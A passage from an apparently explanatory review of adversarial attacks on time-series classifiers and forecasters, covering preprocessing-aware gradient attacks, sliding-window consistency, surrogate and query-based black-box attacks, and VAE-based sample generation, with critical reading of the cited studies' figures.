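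The shared component matters even when both channels have the same scale. Under the study's budgets, both channels can move by 0.12 in the same direction at any time step, but only by 0.02 each in opposite directions. A plain limit of 0.12 per channel would also allow opposite changes of 0.12. At each time step, the pairs of changes allowed by the two-part model cover only about 31% of the square allowed by the plain limit. Channelling appears as a fall in one signal and a rise in the other, so opposite changes are presumably the most useful for imitating or hiding it.

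One weakness of the noise model is that its budgets scale with the standard deviation of each window. If electronic noise stays the same size when the beam losses are flat, it makes up a larger share of that window's standard deviation, so a budget fixed at 0.02 of that standard deviation may be too small.

The other is that every reading may reach its limit at the same time. Suppose that each reading's limit is two standard deviations of the electronic noise, and that a window holds 300 readings from each of two channels. If each of the 600 noise values is divided by its standard deviation and squared, the sum is about 600 ± 35 for real noise, but the attack can reach 2,400. Each reading would look plausible by itself, but the whole pattern would essentially never occur by chance. *MiniFool* (2025), which concerns physics classifiers and not time series, offers an alternative to fixed limits.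 Its attack minimises an objective that combines a χ² statistic of this kind, based on the experimental uncertainties, with the gap between the network's output and the target score. This penalises improbable perturbations even if no single value exceeds a limit.

### Why an attack on normalised data can be impossible

Attack libraries usually perturb whatever the network receives, which at CERN is the normalised and padded window. The study proves that this can produce inputs that no signal could cause. The argument needs only three readings:

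1. The window (1, 2, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.816, so it normalises to about (−1.22, 0, 1.22).
2. Every normalised window has a mean of 0, because normalisation subtracts the mean. It also has a standard deviation of 1, because normalisation divides by the standard deviation. (A constant window is an exception, since its standard deviation is zero.)
3. An attack on the normalised data moves the middle value from 0 to 0.1, which gives (−1.22, 0.1, 1.22). The mean is now about 0.033.
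4. No real signal can therefore normalise to this window.

The same argument works for any longer window and any budget above zero, because changing one value always shifts the mean.

Normalising the altered window again makes it feasible. The result is about (−1.26, 0.07, 1.19), which the raw window (1, 2.08, 3) produces. But the middle value has now moved by only 0.07 instead of 0.1, and the other two have moved as well, so the network may return to its original answer.

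Normalisation also changes which attacks are worth trying. The constant offset from the previous section has no effect, because windows such as (1, 2, 3) and (1.1, 2.1, 3.1) normalise to the same values. The sawtooth is almost unchanged, because it hardly affects the mean or the standard deviation.

Padding creates a similar problem. If the network takes 630 steps and a window contains only 300 readings, the other 330 steps are zeros that no sensor recorded, but an attack on the network's input can change them too. Since the network averages its filter responses over all 630 steps, changes to the padding may affect the result as much as changes to the signal.

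### Carrying gradients through the preprocessing

To avoid impossible inputs, the attack has to change the raw signal and still obtain gradients from the network. The researchers did this by placing an extra layer, which they call a wrapper, in front of the network. It works as follows:

1. The attack proposes three sequences with values between −1 and 1: one shared sequence and one for each channel.
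2. The wrapper multiplies them by their budgets and by each channel's original standard deviation, then adds the result to the raw window.
3. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the altered window and normalises with these new values.
4. It sets the padded steps to zero and passes the window to the network.

All of these steps are differentiable, so backpropagation can compute how the loss depends on the three proposed sequences. The wrapper handles the different budgets, so PGD needs only a single limit of 1 for all three. The researchers could therefore use two standard attack libraries, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), without modifying either.

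The effect of step 3 on the gradient can be written out. Let z be the normalised values of one channel, g the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and σ the channel's standard deviation. The gradient with respect to the raw readings is

(1/σ) · (g − mean(g) − z · mean(g·z))

The two subtracted terms remove the parts of g that would only shift or stretch the window, which normalisation would undo. Suppose that for the window (1, 2, 3) the loss depends only on the middle normalised value, so that g = (0, 1, 0). The formula gives about (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41). The best step is to raise the middle reading and lower both neighbours, because lowering them reduces the mean that normalisation subtracts.

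If each reading may change by 0.1 standard deviations, this step gives the raw window (0.92, 2.08, 2.92), whose middle value normalises to 0.13. An attack on the normalised data with a limit of 0.1 could raise that value only to 0.1. A budget on normalised data therefore admits some impossible inputs and excludes some possible ones, so in principle such a test can make a classifier look more fragile or more robust than it is.

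The study relies on attacks because tools for proving that no adversarial sample exists would need special approximations for the variance, square root and division in the normalisation. Attacks can miss adversarial samples, so the wrapper cannot guarantee that none exist, and the study's robustness figures are upper limits.

### How far the naive attack was wrong

The researchers ran PGD on 296 test windows with the same settings throughout. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 0.939 (278 windows). They define robust accuracy as the share of windows whose predicted label the attack fails to change, which equals 1 minus the fooling rate. Unlike the usual definition, this counts a window that the network misclassified from the start as robust if its label stays the same.

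They report two figures for each result. The first comes from the attack library. For the second, they rebuilt the raw signal, ran it through the deployed pipeline, and counted a success only if the perturbation was admissible and the label still changed.

| Attack | Library | Reported by the library | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full threat model | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Full threat model | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
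| Mean and standard deviation kept from the original window | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Padding open to change | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Naive, with padding protected and windows renormalised | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Naive, without either correction | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

The uncorrected naive attack made the classifier look almost worthless. The library reported that the attack had changed the labels of 268 windows, but only 69 of these changes passed the check. Robust accuracy based on the library's figure would be about 70 percentage points below the result for the full threat model.

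Preprocessing accounts for most of this gap. Protecting the padding and renormalising the windows raises the figure from 0.095 to 0.669. The remaining gap to 0.794 is probably due to the shared component, because the naive attacks could change the two channels independently, up to the same maximum change.

The uncorrected naive attack still did more damage after the check than the attack built for the full threat model (0.767 against 0.794), possibly because the check was less strict than the threat model. The researchers say the check covered the padding and the limits per channel, but do not mention testing whether the channels moved together. If the check left this out, some of the 69 surviving changes may violate the two-part noise model.

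With the same attack and settings under the full threat model, Foolbox changed the label of 61 windows and ART only 48. ART must therefore have missed at least 13 adversarial samples, and Foolbox may have missed others. The share of windows that are both correctly classified and robust may also be below 0.794, because the classifier misclassified 18 windows before the attack. If the attack changed none of those 18 labels, the share is 0.733.

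For about a fifth of the windows, at least one noise pattern within the limits changes the label. Even so, ordinary noise will not change a fifth of the labels, because the attack has to search for these patterns. If the concern is noise rather than sabotage, a test with realistic random noise would estimate how often the classifier fails in practice, while the attack shows how bad the failures could get.

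The researchers then fine-tuned the network on adversarial samples made during training, a method known as adversarial training. They repeated the test at three sizes of perturbation:

| Shared budget | Individual budget | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

The gain is largest, at 18.6 percentage points, when perturbations are twice the size the researchers consider plausible. At the plausible size, the gain is 6.8 points, or 20 windows, and the attack still changes the label of 41 of the 296 windows. The researchers conclude that fully autonomous alignment is still difficult.

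Accuracy without an attack rose from 0.939 to 0.943 after fine-tuning, a difference of one test window. The researchers suggest that the adversarial samples helped as extra training data, which is plausible with so few labelled examples. With such a small difference, though, it is safer to conclude only that fine-tuning did not visibly harm ordinary accuracy.

### One perturbation for all windows

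The results so far treat each window separately, but a sliding window reads the same data many times. If the window holds 100 readings and moves forward by one each time, each reading appears in 100 windows. An attacker who tampers with the sensor can change a reading only once, so every window that includes the reading contains the same change. An attacker who controls the connection between the stored data and the classifier could change the same reading differently in each window. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, treat these as separate threat models. The second attacker is at least as strong as the first, because they can also make the same change in every window.

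Suppose the weights in the first section's linear classifier alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 across 100 readings. The best perturbation of size 0.1 also alternates in sign, and it raises the score by 1.0. When the window moves forward one step, each altered reading is multiplied by a weight of the opposite sign, so the same perturbation lowers the score by 1.0. An attack that works on one window can therefore help the classifier on the next. An attacker who can alter each window separately does not have this problem.

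Some classifiers are less sensitive to a shift. A convolutional network that averages its filter responses over time gives nearly the same output when a pattern moves by one step, so a perturbation that fools it on one window should often fool it on the next.

Overlapping windows must also share their perturbation in the raw signal. In the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the reading 3 normalises to 1.22 in the window (1, 2, 3), to 0 in (2, 3, 4) and to −1.22 in (3, 4, 5). The same change to the raw reading can therefore affect the normalised values differently in each window, so an attack on normalised windows cannot directly keep the changes consistent.

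The CERN study defines an adversarial sequence as a run of consecutive windows that one consistent perturbation causes the classifier to mislabel. Each window may differ from the one before only by the new reading and its perturbation. The sequence is smooth if the class probabilities change by less than a small threshold from one window to the next. The operators look at the trend of the probabilities over the whole scan, so they would probably dismiss one odd window as a glitch, but not a steady run of them.

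To test whether such sequences exist, the researchers took one recorded trace that contained all three classes. They optimised one perturbation jointly over windows 190 to 205, under the main test's limits, to lower the probability of "channeling". The prediction changed smoothly to "partial well" throughout the targeted region, while the rest of the trace looked unchanged. An operator who trusted the classifier could have missed the correct angle.

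This shows that a consistent attack is possible, but one trace cannot show how often it would succeed. The result is also not very surprising, because the network averages over time and the 16 windows share most of their readings if each is a few hundred steps long. A harder test would require the wrong label to persist until most of the readings in the window had been replaced.

### What consistency costs the attacker

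A larger experiment on consistency comes from forecasting, where the model predicts future values instead of a class. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require each reading to have one perturbation, which all windows containing it must share. To find it, they compute the gradient of the loss for every window, then add up the gradients that concern the same reading:

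g(t) = Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂x(t), summed over all windows i that contain reading t

The attack moves the reading in the direction of the sign of this sum, with a momentum term that carries over part of the earlier steps. It will therefore usually make a change that increases the error in 60 windows and reduces it by similar amounts in 36. Each round needs one backward pass per window, so the attack takes about as much computation as PGD.

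They tested this on four forecasting models, which read 96 steps and predict the next 96. The table gives results for one of them, TimesNet, on road-traffic data when the attacker has the model's parameters. For the middle row, they computed a separate FGSM perturbation for each window and picked one of the conflicting values at random for each reading.

| Attack | Increase in mean squared error |
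|---|---|
| FGSM, separate perturbation for each window | 85.9% |
| FGSM, one value per reading picked at random | 3.8% |
| Summed gradients, one value per reading | 15.5% |

The separate perturbations do more than five times as much damage as the best consistent one. Other gradient attacks on separate windows raised the error by 60% to 105%. A test that attacks each window separately can therefore greatly overstate what someone tampering with a sensor could achieve. But the random choice in the middle row is a crude way to make an attack consistent, and averaging the conflicting values might have worked better.

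Their budget also depends on where the scale has its zero, because it allows each reading to change by up to 10% of its own value. A temperature of 20 °C could change by 2 degrees, but the same temperature expressed as 293 K could change by 29. The CERN budgets do not have this problem because they use the standard deviation.

Su and colleagues leave classification to future work. Consistency may hinder an attacker less in classification than in forecasting. In forecasting, each window has its own future values, so the gradients from neighbouring windows may point in different directions. In classification, neighbouring windows usually share the true class and the wrong class that is easiest to reach, which should make their gradients more alike. The CERN trace fits this explanation but is too little evidence to confirm it.

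The length of the window has a less obvious effect. Kumar and colleagues studied classifiers of human activity and spoken keywords. They prove a limit on how much average accuracy an attack can cost if the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input:

loss of accuracy ≤ w · erf(ε / (2√2 σ))

Here w is the number of items in a window, ε the average Euclidean size of the perturbation per item, and erf the Gauss error function. If ε is a tenth of σ, the error function gives about 0.04. A window of two items can then lose at most 8 percentage points, but for 26 items the limit exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. An item can be large; in the main activity experiment, each window had two items, each a block of 250 time steps from six motion channels.

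The researchers conclude from this that short windows are safer in terms of provable robustness. A weaker guarantee for long windows does not mean that attacks do more harm to them in practice. In a forecasting test by Su and colleagues, the error under attack fell as the input grew from 48 to 120 steps, though part of that fall may reflect better forecasts from longer inputs. Neither result shows that shortening a given classifier's window would make it more robust in practice, and a short window may miss the event that the classifier should recognise.

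### Attacks on a live signal

Both consistent attacks above start from a complete recording. Someone who tampers with a sensor while the plant is running does not know the future readings and cannot change the past ones. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes this situation for speech systems, where the attacker hears the start of a word and can add noise only to the rest. The paper points to a trade-off between observation and action, since waiting gives the attacker more information about the signal but leaves less of it to change.

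An attack on a sliding-window classifier also takes time to build up. The first window after the attack begins contains only one altered reading. In a classifier with 100 equal-sized weights, that reading shifts the score by 0.01 if the attacker can always match the sign of the weights, and the shift reaches its full size of 1.0 only after 100 steps. At one reading per second, the classifier has more than a minute and a half to detect a fault before the attack reaches full strength. Normalisation adds more uncertainty, because the normalised value of an altered reading depends on readings that have not yet arrived.

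A live attacker may also choose when to act. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies this for regression, using a convolutional network that forecasts a household's power use one step ahead. The attacker has the model's parameters but only a limited buffer of recent data. At each step, a second model gives an interval that should contain the next value with a set probability. The attacker acts only if this interval is among the widest in recent history, for example in the top 10%. Wide intervals normally indicate low confidence, and the paper notes that they widen when demand is volatile, but it also describes them as a sign of high confidence.

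The researchers report that selective attacks produced up to 2.42 times the error of an existing attack that does not choose its moments. This figure compares two attacks, each measured only on the steps it altered, and does not compare attacked forecasts with clean ones. Steps with wide intervals are harder to forecast even if nobody interferes, so the choice of steps alone could produce a large ratio. The results for FGSM on data from 25 houses in Texas support this suspicion:

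| Perturbation budget | Error, selective attack | Error, non-selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 |
| 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 |

Tripling the budget raises the error of the selective attack by 0.027, compared with 0.063 for the other attack. Extending both trends in a straight line to a budget of zero gives errors of about 0.22 for the selective attack and 0.07 for the other. This is a rough estimate from three points, but it suggests that most of the selective attack's advantage would remain if the attacker changed nothing.

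## Attacks when the classifier's gradients are unavailable

An attacker without the classifier's parameters cannot compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD need. The attacker may still be able to submit a series and see the output, either a probability for each class or only a label. The attacker can then train a surrogate model on these outputs and attack the surrogate, or submit many slightly different series and keep the changes that move the classifier closer to an error.

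### Why nearest-neighbour DTW gives no usable gradient

A nearest-neighbour classifier is difficult to attack with gradients even when the attacker has the whole model. Suppose it stores two training series, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) with the label "normal" and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) with the label "fault". A new series with the value 0.3 at all five steps has a DTW distance of 1.5 from the first and 3.5 from the second, so the classifier labels it "normal". Raising one reading by 0.01 changes the distances to 1.51 and 3.49 but leaves the label the same. The label jumps only when the two distances become equal. Its gradient at the new series is therefore zero, which gives FGSM no direction in which to change the readings.

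The distances in a nearest-neighbour classifier respond to small changes in the input, so Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) go slightly too far in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* when they write that such models have no notion of gradients at all. Oregi and colleagues used this sensitivity by replacing the choice of the closest series with a softmax, and Belkhouja and colleagues differentiate a dynamic time warping (DTW) loss by holding one alignment fixed. Calculating the distances requires the stored training series, so an attacker who sees only labels needs another method. Karim and colleagues use a surrogate model.

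### Training a surrogate on the classifier's answers

Their method relies on distillation, a technique for compressing a large model by training a small one to imitate it. As an attack, it works as follows:

1. The attacker collects series of the kind that the classifier reads. Karim and colleagues used half of each UCR test set, which the attacked classifier had not seen in training.
2. The attacker submits each series once and records the answer.
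3. The attacker trains a surrogate to give the same answers. Karim and colleagues chose LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers.
4. The attacker computes altered series with the surrogate's gradients.
5. The attacker submits the altered series to the original classifier and counts how many labels change.

The surrogate's training loss is

γ · H(classifier's answer, surrogate's answer) + (1 − γ) · H(true label, surrogate's answer)

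where H is the cross-entropy, which is low when the surrogate gives a high probability to the right class. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only labels and γ is 1, so the surrogate never learns the true labels. In a second setting, γ is 0.5 and the attacker also sees probabilities.

A nearest-neighbour classifier does not output probabilities, so Karim and colleagues compute them by negating the smallest distance to each class and applying a softmax. For example, distances of 1.5 and 3.5 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. When they train the surrogate on probabilities, they also flatten them with a temperature of 10. A confident prediction such as (0.99, 0.009, 0.001) becomes about (0.47, 0.29, 0.24), so the surrogate can learn that the series resembles the second class more than the third.

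Karim and colleagues call this second setting a white-box attack, even for nearest-neighbour DTW. That classifier has no gradients, so the attack still uses the surrogate's.

### When samples transfer

An adversarial sample transfers if it was computed on one model and also fools another. In the strictest setting for transfer attacks, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies, the attacker does not query the target while creating the samples. Distillation is less strict because it needs one query to the target for each training series.

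For the linear classifier from the first section, transfer depends on how many of the surrogate's weight signs match the classifier's. An attacker who knows the signs of all 100 weights can shift the score by 1.0. If the attacker uses the surrogate's signs instead and 75 of them match, 75 changes push the score in the intended direction and 25 push it back, so the shift is 0.5. If only 50 match, the changes cancel and the score does not shift.

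High accuracy does not guarantee that the signs match. Suppose temperature and pressure both reveal a fault, but the classifier relies on temperature and the surrogate on pressure. The two models may agree on every unaltered series, yet an attack computed on the surrogate will mostly change the pressure readings, which the classifier ignores.

Baronov and colleagues advise training the surrogate on the same data as the target and, ideally, with a similar architecture and hyperparameters, so that the two models' losses rise in similar directions. The early transfer test by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues came close to these conditions, since both networks were convolutional and were trained on the same series.

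A surrogate may not need an architecture similar to the target's. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) compares three surrogates for attacks on language models that classify network traffic. Attacks built with logistic regression, a linear model, succeeded in 50.5% of cases on average, and those built with XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, in 50.1%. Neither surrogate resembles a language model. However, the inputs were tables of traffic features, not sequences of readings, so the temporal patterns that distinguish one time-series architecture from another had little effect.

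Researchers disagree on whether a robust surrogate produces adversarial samples that transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended image classifiers by robustness and tests one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. With about ten models, though, the test could easily miss a moderate correlation. *Defense That Attacks* argues that robust models do make better surrogates. Both could be right if defended models make better surrogates than undefended ones but differ little among themselves.

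Recent work on sequences mostly tests transfer between similar models. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) reports good transfer between transformers that differ in patch size, width and number of layers. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) presents an attack on transformers paired with an explainer, a model that marks which parts of a series supported the label. The attack aims to change the label while controlling the explanation. Samples computed on one pair also worked on a separately trained pair, and worked better than PGD's. The researchers stress that this is evidence of transfer, not a fully black-box attack. Since both pairs contained a transformer, the experiment also doesn't show how well the samples would transfer to a different kind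 of classifier.

Su and colleagues computed perturbations on one of four forecasting models, the surrogate, and measured the error of the other three. Their method, which sums gradients over overlapping windows, increased the error by nearly twice as much as the next-best attack. Summing may average out directions specific to the surrogate. If so, the consistency across windows that weakens an attack on a known model would help it transfer to other models.

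### The adversarial transformation network

Once the attacker has a surrogate, any white-box attack will do for step 4. Karim and colleagues train a second network to produce the altered series. Baluja and Fischer had proposed such an adversarial transformation network for images in 2017. The network g takes a series x and outputs a whole new series x̂ = g(x). Its training loss is

L = β · L_x(x̂, x) + L_y(f(x̂), r(f(x), t))

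Here f gives the class probabilities of the attacked model or its surrogate. The first term measures how far the new series is from the original. The second measures how far the probabilities for the new series are from a goal r, in which the target class t has the highest probability. A larger β gives closeness to the original more weight relative to misclassification.

The simplest goal would give the target class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Karim and colleagues use Baluja and Fischer's "reranking" instead, which asks for a smaller change. It raises the target's probability to α times the highest probability, leaves the others alone, and rescales them all to add up to 1. With α = 1.5, the third class as the target and original probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this gives:

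- target: 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05;
- before rescaling: (0.7, 0.2, 1.05), which adds up to 1.95;
- goal: about (0.36, 0.10, 0.54).

The third class now has the highest probability, and the first class still ranks above the second. The squared distance from the original probabilities to this goal is about 0.32, compared with 1.34 to (0, 0, 1), so the network should be able to reach the goal with less distortion.

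The version by Karim and colleagues, the gradient adversarial transformation network, has a second input: the gradient of the target class's probability with respect to each reading. This tells the network which readings matter. For each training series, a first pass through the surrogate gives the probabilities and the gradient. The network then outputs its altered series, and a second pass gives the new probabilities to compare with the goal. After training, a new sample takes one gradient from the surrogate and one pass through the network, which a small portable device could manage. (Later versions use a variational autoencoder, and GENADA is a more recent attack that also trains a generator.)

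The loss discourages large changes, but no perturbation budget limits them. Karim and colleagues tried five values of β, from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Two unrelated normalised series have a mean squared difference of about 2. If the first term is a mean squared difference, replacing a series with an unrelated one would add only about 0.02 to the loss at β = 0.01, whereas reaching the goal in the example lowers it by 0.32. The loss may therefore do little to keep the network's changes small.

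### The test on 42 datasets

Karim and colleagues tested the attack on 42 UCR datasets, mainly from sensors and heart recordings. They attacked nearest-neighbour DTW and a fully convolutional network, with class 1 as the target. They counted a success if the classifier labelled the original series correctly and gave the altered one a different label, even if that label was not the target. The table shows these counts for five datasets. In the last column, the attack used the network's own gradients, without a surrogate.

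| Dataset | DTW, labels only | DTW, probabilities | Network, labels only | Network, own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | 1,843 | 1,295 | 543 | 2,805 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 249 | 247 | 103 | 796 |
| PigCVP | 3 | 3 | 1 | 42 |
| ShakeGestureWiimoteZ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Trace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paper reports counts rather than success rates. The UCR test sets for Wafer and PigCVP contain 6,164 and 208 series, and the attack used half of each, so the label-only attack on DTW succeeded on about 60% of the series used from Wafer but only 3% of those from PigCVP. The surrogate and the generating network had trained on these same series, but the researchers report that the attack also worked on the unseen half of each test set.

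The researchers conclude that all 42 datasets were susceptible, but the table shows that very few labels changed on some of them. On Trace, three of the four attacks found no adversarial samples until the researchers changed the target to class 2, and the label-only attack on the network then found only one. Their conclusion therefore means only that, on every dataset, some choice of attack and target changed at least one label. Almost any classifier would be susceptible in this sense, because some series are likely to lie close to a class boundary.

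The changes were also large. In the label-only attack on DTW, the mean squared difference was typically around 0.13, or a typical change of 0.36 standard deviations per reading on normalised data. The usual budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm allows a mean squared difference of at most 0.01. These averages seem to include failed attempts, since the paper also reports one for Trace, where no attempt succeeded. Random noise of the same size might also have changed some labels, so a comparison with it would have made the small counts easier to interpret.

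The large counts are more informative. On Wafer, a surrogate trained only on labels fooled a classifier that has no gradients. Access to probabilities did not significantly change the number of successes against DTW, so hiding a nearest-neighbour classifier's distances may give it little protection from this attack.

On FordA, attacks using the network's own gradients produced nearly eight times as many adversarial samples as attacks using the label-only surrogate.

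The paper contradicts itself on whether the network or DTW is more vulnerable to label-only attacks. It reports more adversarial samples for the network than for DTW in one passage, but calls the network the least susceptible in another. The detailed counts support the second statement, since more attacks succeeded against DTW on over 30 of the 42 datasets. This does not establish that DTW is the weaker classifier, because LeNet-5 may have imitated DTW better than it imitated the network.

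### Searching with queries

An attacker can avoid relying on transfer by querying the real classifier throughout the attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) distinguishes score-based attacks, which need the class probabilities, from decision-based attacks, which need only the label. According to the paper, a successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries.

A score-based attack can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring the change in the target class's probability. Methods such as SPSA and AutoZOOM change all the readings at once in a random direction, which saves queries but gives a noisy estimate. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* with a score that is the product of two readings. When the readings are (2, 3), the true gradient is (3, 2), so the attacker should raise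 both. A test in the direction (1, −1) gives the estimate (1, −1), which has the wrong sign for the second reading.

They attribute such errors to the nonlinearity of recurrent and attention-based models, but the linear score 3x₁ + 2x₂ gives the same wrong estimate. In this example, at least, the error comes from testing too few directions. A second test in the direction (1, 1) gives (5, 5), and the average of the two estimates is the correct gradient (3, 2).

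Changing one value at a time avoids the error but takes a query for every value. Ding and colleagues therefore first search for the time steps that matter most. Their method, BlackTreeS, works as follows:

1. It divides the series into four regions, raises all the readings in one region slightly and measures how much the target's probability changes. It repeats this for each region.
2. It keeps the 20 most influential regions (or all of them while there are fewer), divides each into four and tests again, until the regions are single time steps.
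3. It estimates the gradient separately at the 20 steps that remain and changes the readings there.
4. If the label is still wrong for the attacker, it repeats the search on the altered series, up to a limit of 100 changed positions.

For a series of length T, with K regions kept and D branches at each split, the search takes on the order of K · D · log_D(T) queries. Their UWave dataset has 315 time steps and three channels. Following the steps above, one search needs roughly 160 to 200 queries, and estimating the gradients at 20 steps on three channels takes another 60. Estimating the gradient separately at every time step and channel would take 945. Five rounds, each with a search for new positions, would need more than 1,000 queries. If the attacker could submit series only through a real sensor at one reading per second, 1,000 separate windows would take over three and a half days.

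Ding and colleagues tested targeted attacks on five networks, using 88 test series from UWave's eight classes and a nominal budget of 0.3. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the networks and the mean over all five. The last column is the share of altered series that a detector caught. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each series, and it flags those it reconstructs badly.

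| Attack | Recurrent (BiRNN) | Convolutional (CNN) | Self-attention | Mean of five | Detected, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, white-box | 22.7 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| Surrogate | 2.3 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 99.8 |
| SPSA | 14.8 | 98.9 | 51.1 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| AutoZOOM | 18.2 | 100.0 | 67.1 | 52.3 | 91.8 |
| BlackTreeS | 26.1 | 100.0 | 73.9 | 57.5 | 14.3 |

The surrogate attack performed worst of these, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the diversity of time-series architectures making the target classifier hard to imitate. The type of attack probably matters too, so the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. A targeted attack must move the series into one particular class, so the surrogate has to match the classifier's boundary with that class, whereas Karim and colleagues counted any change of label as a success.

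Oddly, three attacks without access to the classifier's gradients beat PGD, which had access. On the convolutional network, SPSA succeeded on 98.9% of the series and PGD on 58.0%. A well-tuned PGD with exact gradients and the same perturbation budget should do at least about as well, so the white-box baseline was probably weak. The budgets may also have differed, because BlackTreeS's published algorithm caps the gradient estimate used in each step but does not project the total change back into the budget.

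BlackTreeS has a slightly higher success rate than AutoZOOM, with a difference of 7 of 88 series on the recurrent network. Its advantage in avoiding detection is much larger, presumably because changing fewer positions keeps the reconstruction error low. However, the detector was not designed for such sparse changes, and a defender could look for isolated jumps instead.

Searching for which positions to change makes the attack more successful. When Ding and colleagues chose the same number of positions at random, the mean success rate fell from 57.5% to 27.5% on UWave and from 70.3% to 50.3% on Climate. It fell less on Eye, which has only two classes, from 93.8% to 82.3%.

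BlackTreeS needs probabilities, so it cannot attack a nearest-neighbour classifier that returns only labels. The Boundary Attack, which *ReLATE+* (2025) includes among its black-box attacks, starts from a series that the classifier already mislabels and gradually moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. In the DTW example above, the attacker could start at 1 for all five readings and move halfway towards 0.3. The series at 0.65 is still a "fault", but the next halfway point, 0.475, is "normal". The boundary must lie between them, and each further query halves the gap. Finding one point on the boundary therefore takes few queries, but finding the one closest to the original takes many more. If the starting series is a real fault, the attacker must also move far enough from it that the true label becomes "normal" again.

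### Pretrained models

Many pretrained time-series models have public parameters, so attackers can compute their gradients. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared PGD, which uses gradients, with SimBA, which needs only queries, on six of these models and eight datasets. All six are forecasting models, so the results apply only indirectly to classifiers. The table shows the increase in error divided by the error without an attack, so 1 means the error doubled. Each range covers the eight datasets.

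| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |

Access to gradients made attacks on TimesFM much more effective, but SimBA did more damage than PGD to TimeMoE on all eight datasets. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its subnetworks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this switching disrupts the gradients. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert their inputs to discrete values, which limits access to gradients, but SimBA still raised their errors, so a model without useful gradients is not necessarily robust, as was also the case with nearest-neighbour DTW.

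A third attack, ZOO, was the weakest. It estimates gradients one reading at a time, so a full gradient estimate for an input of 128 readings takes at least 128 queries. ZOO had at most 500 queries, enough for fewer than four full gradient steps, compared with 300 for PGD. Its poor result may mainly reflect this query limit.

As in the forecasting study by Su and colleagues, the budget depends on the unit of measurement, here because it is a multiple of the input's variance. For a temperature series with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a budget of 0.25 allows a change of 1 °C if the data are in Celsius, but 1.8 °C if they are in Fahrenheit.

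Zhang and colleagues attacked each model directly and did not test transfer. For classifiers, the more worrying case may be a company that fine-tunes a public model on its own data. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes that an attacker can compute adversarial samples on the public encoder and that these still work after fine-tuning. The attacker would then have a surrogate that shares the target's architecture and much of its training, without having sent any queries. How well such samples work against time-series classifiers probably depends on how much fine-tuning changes the encoder. If the company trains only a new final layer, the surrogate's internal features are identical to the target's.

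## Generating adversarial samples with a variational autoencoder

The attack by Karim and colleagues uses a generator, a network that reads a series and outputs an altered version of it. Harford, Karim and Darabi (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Samples on Multivariate Time Series using Variational Autoencoders*, extended the attack to several channels and replaced the generator with a variational autoencoder (VAE). They report that this raised the share of successful adversarial samples. But a VAE differs from an ordinary network in several ways, so it is harder to tell what caused the improvement.

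### How a variational autoencoder works

An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses a series into a few numbers and a decoder network that reconstructs the series from them. Suppose every 100-second temperature recording contains a single pulse, and the recordings differ only in when the pulse occurs and how high it is. Two numbers are then enough to reconstruct all 100 readings. These numbers are called hidden variables because no sensor measures them directly, and the space of their possible values is called the latent space.

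An ordinary autoencoder maps each series to one point in the latent space. As *L-GTA* (2025) explains, a VAE instead maps it to a probability distribution, typically a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each latent variable. The VAE then samples a point from this distribution and decodes it.

*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) specifies a small VAE for univariate series of 1,024 readings, layer by layer:

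1. Three convolutional layers each halve the length of the series, from 1,024 steps to 128. The last layer has 128 filters, so its output contains 128 × 128 = 16,384 values.
2. One linear layer turns these values into 32 means, and another turns them into the logarithms of 32 variances. A logarithm may be any number, so the network cannot produce a negative variance.
3. The VAE draws one value for each of the 32 latent variables.
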